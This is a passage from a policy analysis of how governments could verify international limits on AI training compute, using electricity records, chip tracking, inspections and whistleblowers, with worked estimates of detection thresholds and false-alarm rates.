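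Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical and recommend tracking chips instead. They point out that 5,000 H100s draw only about 6 MW. That figure covers little more than the servers. Under the first section's assumptions, the whole facility would need about 9 MW, which is still less than many factories use. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s. Even if splitting a training run among them required 30% more computing, they could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 22 days.

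Scher and Thiergart also object that monitoring electricity use would capture too much besides AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to other work. A rule requiring governments to declare every data center above 5 MW would cover many sites without AI chips, including some that run classified networks. Baker and colleagues likewise prefer to account for computing rather than electricity, because electricity has so many other uses. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction alongside the chips.

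A draft treaty gives electricity a narrower role. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

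In an appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues treat unusually high power use as grounds for an inspection. They suggest, for example, that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a secret data center. This is a sensible use of an ambiguous record, because the record can justify an inspection without proving what the power is used for. But it covers only part of what the draft would ban, because sixteen H100s need about 30 kilowatts of facility power, too little to stand out among ordinary commercial customers.

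### How quickly a site reaches a threshold

The table shows how long a site would take to complete training runs of different sizes, on the same assumptions as the 100 MW example (H100s, 8-bit numbers, 35% utilization and a peak PUE of 1.3).

| Facility power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 32 days | 10 months | 9 years | 86 years |
| 10 MW | 3 days | 32 days | 10 months | 9 years |
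| 100 MW | 8 hours | 3 days | 32 days | 10 months |
| 1 GW | 45 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days | 32 days |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit total training computation. Two would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and the draft treaty above 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, though it doesn't ban them.

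Verifying these limits requires very different searches. To complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 350 MW, which requires major transmission equipment and would be noticeable in satellite images. Completing 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only about 350 kW, well within what an ordinary commercial building can draw.

Existing electricity rules would miss many sites that could break the lower limits. A site just below the 75 MW threshold in Texas could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four days. A site at the European reporting threshold of 500 kW of IT power would need about seven weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. China's energy review exempts projects that use less than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is enough electricity for six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

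Timing is a problem at large sites too. A new campus leaves records years before it opens, so a government could learn about it in time to object. But a 100 MW site that already serves users could switch to training and cross the 10²⁴ limit in a working day. By the time a monthly electricity bill arrived, the site could have finished more than 90 training runs of that size. For existing sites, inspectors would need continuous monitoring inside the building.

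Electricity records work better for verifying limits on computing speed. Two of the proposals would ban systems faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If those limits refer to peak 8-bit speed, they correspond to about 9.5 and 95 MW of facility power with H100s, or 5.4 and 54 MW with Blackwell chips. The length of a training run doesn't matter for a speed limit, so an analyst needs fewer assumptions to decide whether a site is suspiciously large. However, a developer could still train a large model within the limit by taking longer.

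A power threshold that works today may not work for long. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year, chips perform about 1.6 times as much computing per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three. If both trends continued, a model that needs 100 MW to train now would need about 21 MW in a year and less than 5 MW in two. The draft treaty would restrict research on AI algorithms partly for this reason. Without such restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and searching for smaller sites.

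### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, finding hidden computing will become unmanageable before the other problems an agreement would have to solve. They conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, if nobody tried to hide them. They caution that this figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

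Below 10 MW, the building and its power use look increasingly ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 1 MW, like a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and draws about 100 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this load with those of millions of individual American businesses.

A 10 MW site would need several months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who could find every site above 10 MW would therefore have a reasonable chance of enforcing a 10²⁶ FLOP limit against a developer trying to exceed it quickly at a single site. They could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP this way, and a developer willing to wait a year could exceed even 10²⁶ FLOP on 10 MW.

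Verification is harder if owners conceal their sites. They can disguise a building's purpose, cooling or power supply, for example by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000, which would need more than 100 MW even with Blackwell chips. But a site of that size could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 days and 10²⁷ in less than six months, so concealment could threaten even the highest of the proposed limits.

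These are judgments about what inspectors could miss, and nobody has tested them against a state that was trying to hide a large site. On-site generation also leaves traces, as the thermal images of xAI's turbines showed, so keeping a site out of one kind of record can make it easier to find in another.

### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose ten of a country's 2,010 customers with steady demand of around 10 MW are undeclared AI sites. The other 2,000 are factories, cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centers and so on. A test based on power records flags 90% of the AI sites, or nine, and 5% of the others, or 100. These numbers are invented for illustration, though the error rates are lower than those in the substation study described earlier.

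The test flags nine AI sites and 100 innocent customers, so 92% of those flagged are innocent. Inspectors could then apply a second test, such as searching satellite images for distinctive cooling equipment. If the second test has the same error rates as the power test, and its errors are independent, inspectors who visit only the sites flagged by both tests would visit about eight AI sites and five innocent customers.

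| Sites that inspectors visit | AI sites (of 10) | Innocent sites (of 2,000) | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the power test | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| Flagged by both tests, with independent errors | 8.1 | 5 | 38% |
| Flagged by either test | 9.9 | 195 | 95% |
| Flagged by both tests, with shared errors | 8.1 | 52.5 | 87% |

Visiting only the sites that both tests flag cuts the number of visits from 109 to 13 but misses about two of the ten AI sites. Visiting every site that either test flags would catch nearly all of them, but would also mean 195 visits to innocent customers. The better choice depends on whether the parties worry more about missing a violation or about wrongly accusing each other.

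The last row shows why the second source has to be independent. It assumes that half of the power test's false alarms are ordinary data centers, and that the satellite test flags all of them because they have the same cooling equipment as AI sites. The satellite test then removes fewer than half of the false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power and satellite monitoring as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. That is a good argument for detecting concealed sites, but both tests can still flag an ordinary data center that looks like an AI site and uses power like one.

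Searching for smaller sites produces more false positives. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If lowering the search to 1 MW raised the number of innocent customers in the example from 2,000 to 20,000, the power test alone would flag 1,000 of them. Two independent tests would still leave 50 of them flagged, compared with about eight AI sites.

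Power records work much better when other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose an employee's tip points to one county with 20 such customers, only one of which is an AI site. On average, the same test would flag 0.9 AI sites and 0.95 others, so a flagged customer would have almost an even chance of being the AI site.

### Following up with inspections

Inspectors who visit a suspicious building can quickly tell whether it is a smelter or a data center. Scher and colleagues note that server racks and cooling equipment are obvious from inside. Inspectors can then count the chips, which removes the largest uncertainty in estimating a site's computing capacity from its power. But they can't tell from looking at the racks what the chips were used for before the visit.

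Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about inspections, because an inspector walking through a data center would see little besides the layout and the hardware they came to check. Governments accepted inspections at more sensitive sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Repeatedly inspecting millions of chips would take too many people, so Harack and colleagues recommend a full check when a site enters the system and smaller checks afterwards.

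Inspections on demand, known as challenge inspections, are harder to agree on because a government could use an odd power reading as an excuse to enter a military base. In the worked example, most suspicious readings would have innocent explanations, so the inspected government would often have a legitimate complaint. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from military sites so that inspectors have less reason to visit them.

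Inspectors also need options short of a formal accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, closer monitoring, or a temporary shutdown of the chips. An unexplained 10 MW load would justify the request. The owner might resolve the question without a visit by providing a utility contract, a product catalog and a few photographs.

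### Tracking chips

Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so an agreement could require tracking the chips from the factory to the data center. A chip is also useful evidence wherever it goes, whereas a power record helps only if the analyst can work out what is using the electricity.

Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular owners. They expect further work could trace all but around a million of the rest. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In 2025, US officials estimated that only 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were there. With estimates that far apart, sales records can't rule out a large hidden stock.

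Electricity records can narrow the possibilities that chip records leave open. A million H100-equivalents running at once would need between 1 and 2 GW of facility power, depending on the type of chip. That would be very hard to hide at one site. But the same chips could be spread across 100 sites of 10 to 20 MW each, and an inspector would then be looking for customers of ordinary size.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments could reliably track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement began, because no new chips could reach hidden sites after that. On that view, electricity records are most useful in the first months of an agreement, when governments are checking each other's lists of existing sites. The records would also be a backup if chip tracking failed.

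### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that electricity meters and chip registers don't show, such as the purpose of a training run. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The contributor lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Connection studies and permits would help inspectors find such people to interview, because they often name engineers and contractors.

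Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial misconduct. Three whistleblowers, who together received $83 million, provided information that contributed to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch in 2016. The US government wants such reports, but a government breaking an AI treaty would try to prevent them and could choose a small, loyal staff. Baker and colleagues also warn that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

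Whistleblowers are valuable, but a government can't predict when they will come forward, and a lack of tips is poor evidence of compliance. Electricity records are available more regularly but provide less information, so there is good reason to collect both.

### Would firms and states start withholding their records?

Companies already keep many electricity records secret for commercial reasons. If a utility filing could also trigger an international inspection, they would have another reason to ask for redactions, file through little-known subsidiaries or generate their own power. Governments might support these efforts.

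States also have security reasons to keep electricity records private. Harack and colleagues note that detailed information about a power grid is strategically valuable, so revealing it to a rival can make a country less secure. A list of AI sites could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

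Scher and colleagues are less concerned, arguing that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different information. The annual consumption of a known data center reveals little that a satellite image doesn't, but a map of every large load and the lines that serve it would be much more useful to an attacker.

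Unequal disclosure may be the strongest reason for states to hold back. American utility cases and air permits are far more open than China's energy reviews, so a system based on public records would put American sites under closer scrutiny. American officials could respond by demanding equal access to Chinese records or by closing their own. Closing their own would be easier, but it would deprive ratepayers and local residents of information they use for other purposes.

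Some of this evidence would be hard to withhold. New power plants would still usually need regulators' approval, and even if a government sealed the files, it would have trouble hiding the plants. In a country that normally publishes its permits, a sudden gap in the record could also attract attention.

Governments could also share the records confidentially. Harack and colleagues discuss a system in which one side submits details of its grid and the other submits its intelligence estimates. A computer that both trust would compare them and report only whether they conflict. Carefully chosen questions could still reveal more than intended about the grid, and the answers could show how much the other side already knew. Harack and colleagues think the idea has potential but needs more study.

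A simpler arrangement would follow the Louisiana case, where outside experts could see the data center's demand figures but not publish them. Inspectors with similar access could compare a sealed contract with the site's declaration, and the public version would not change. This would do the company little commercial harm, and its government would have less reason to close records that other people rely on.
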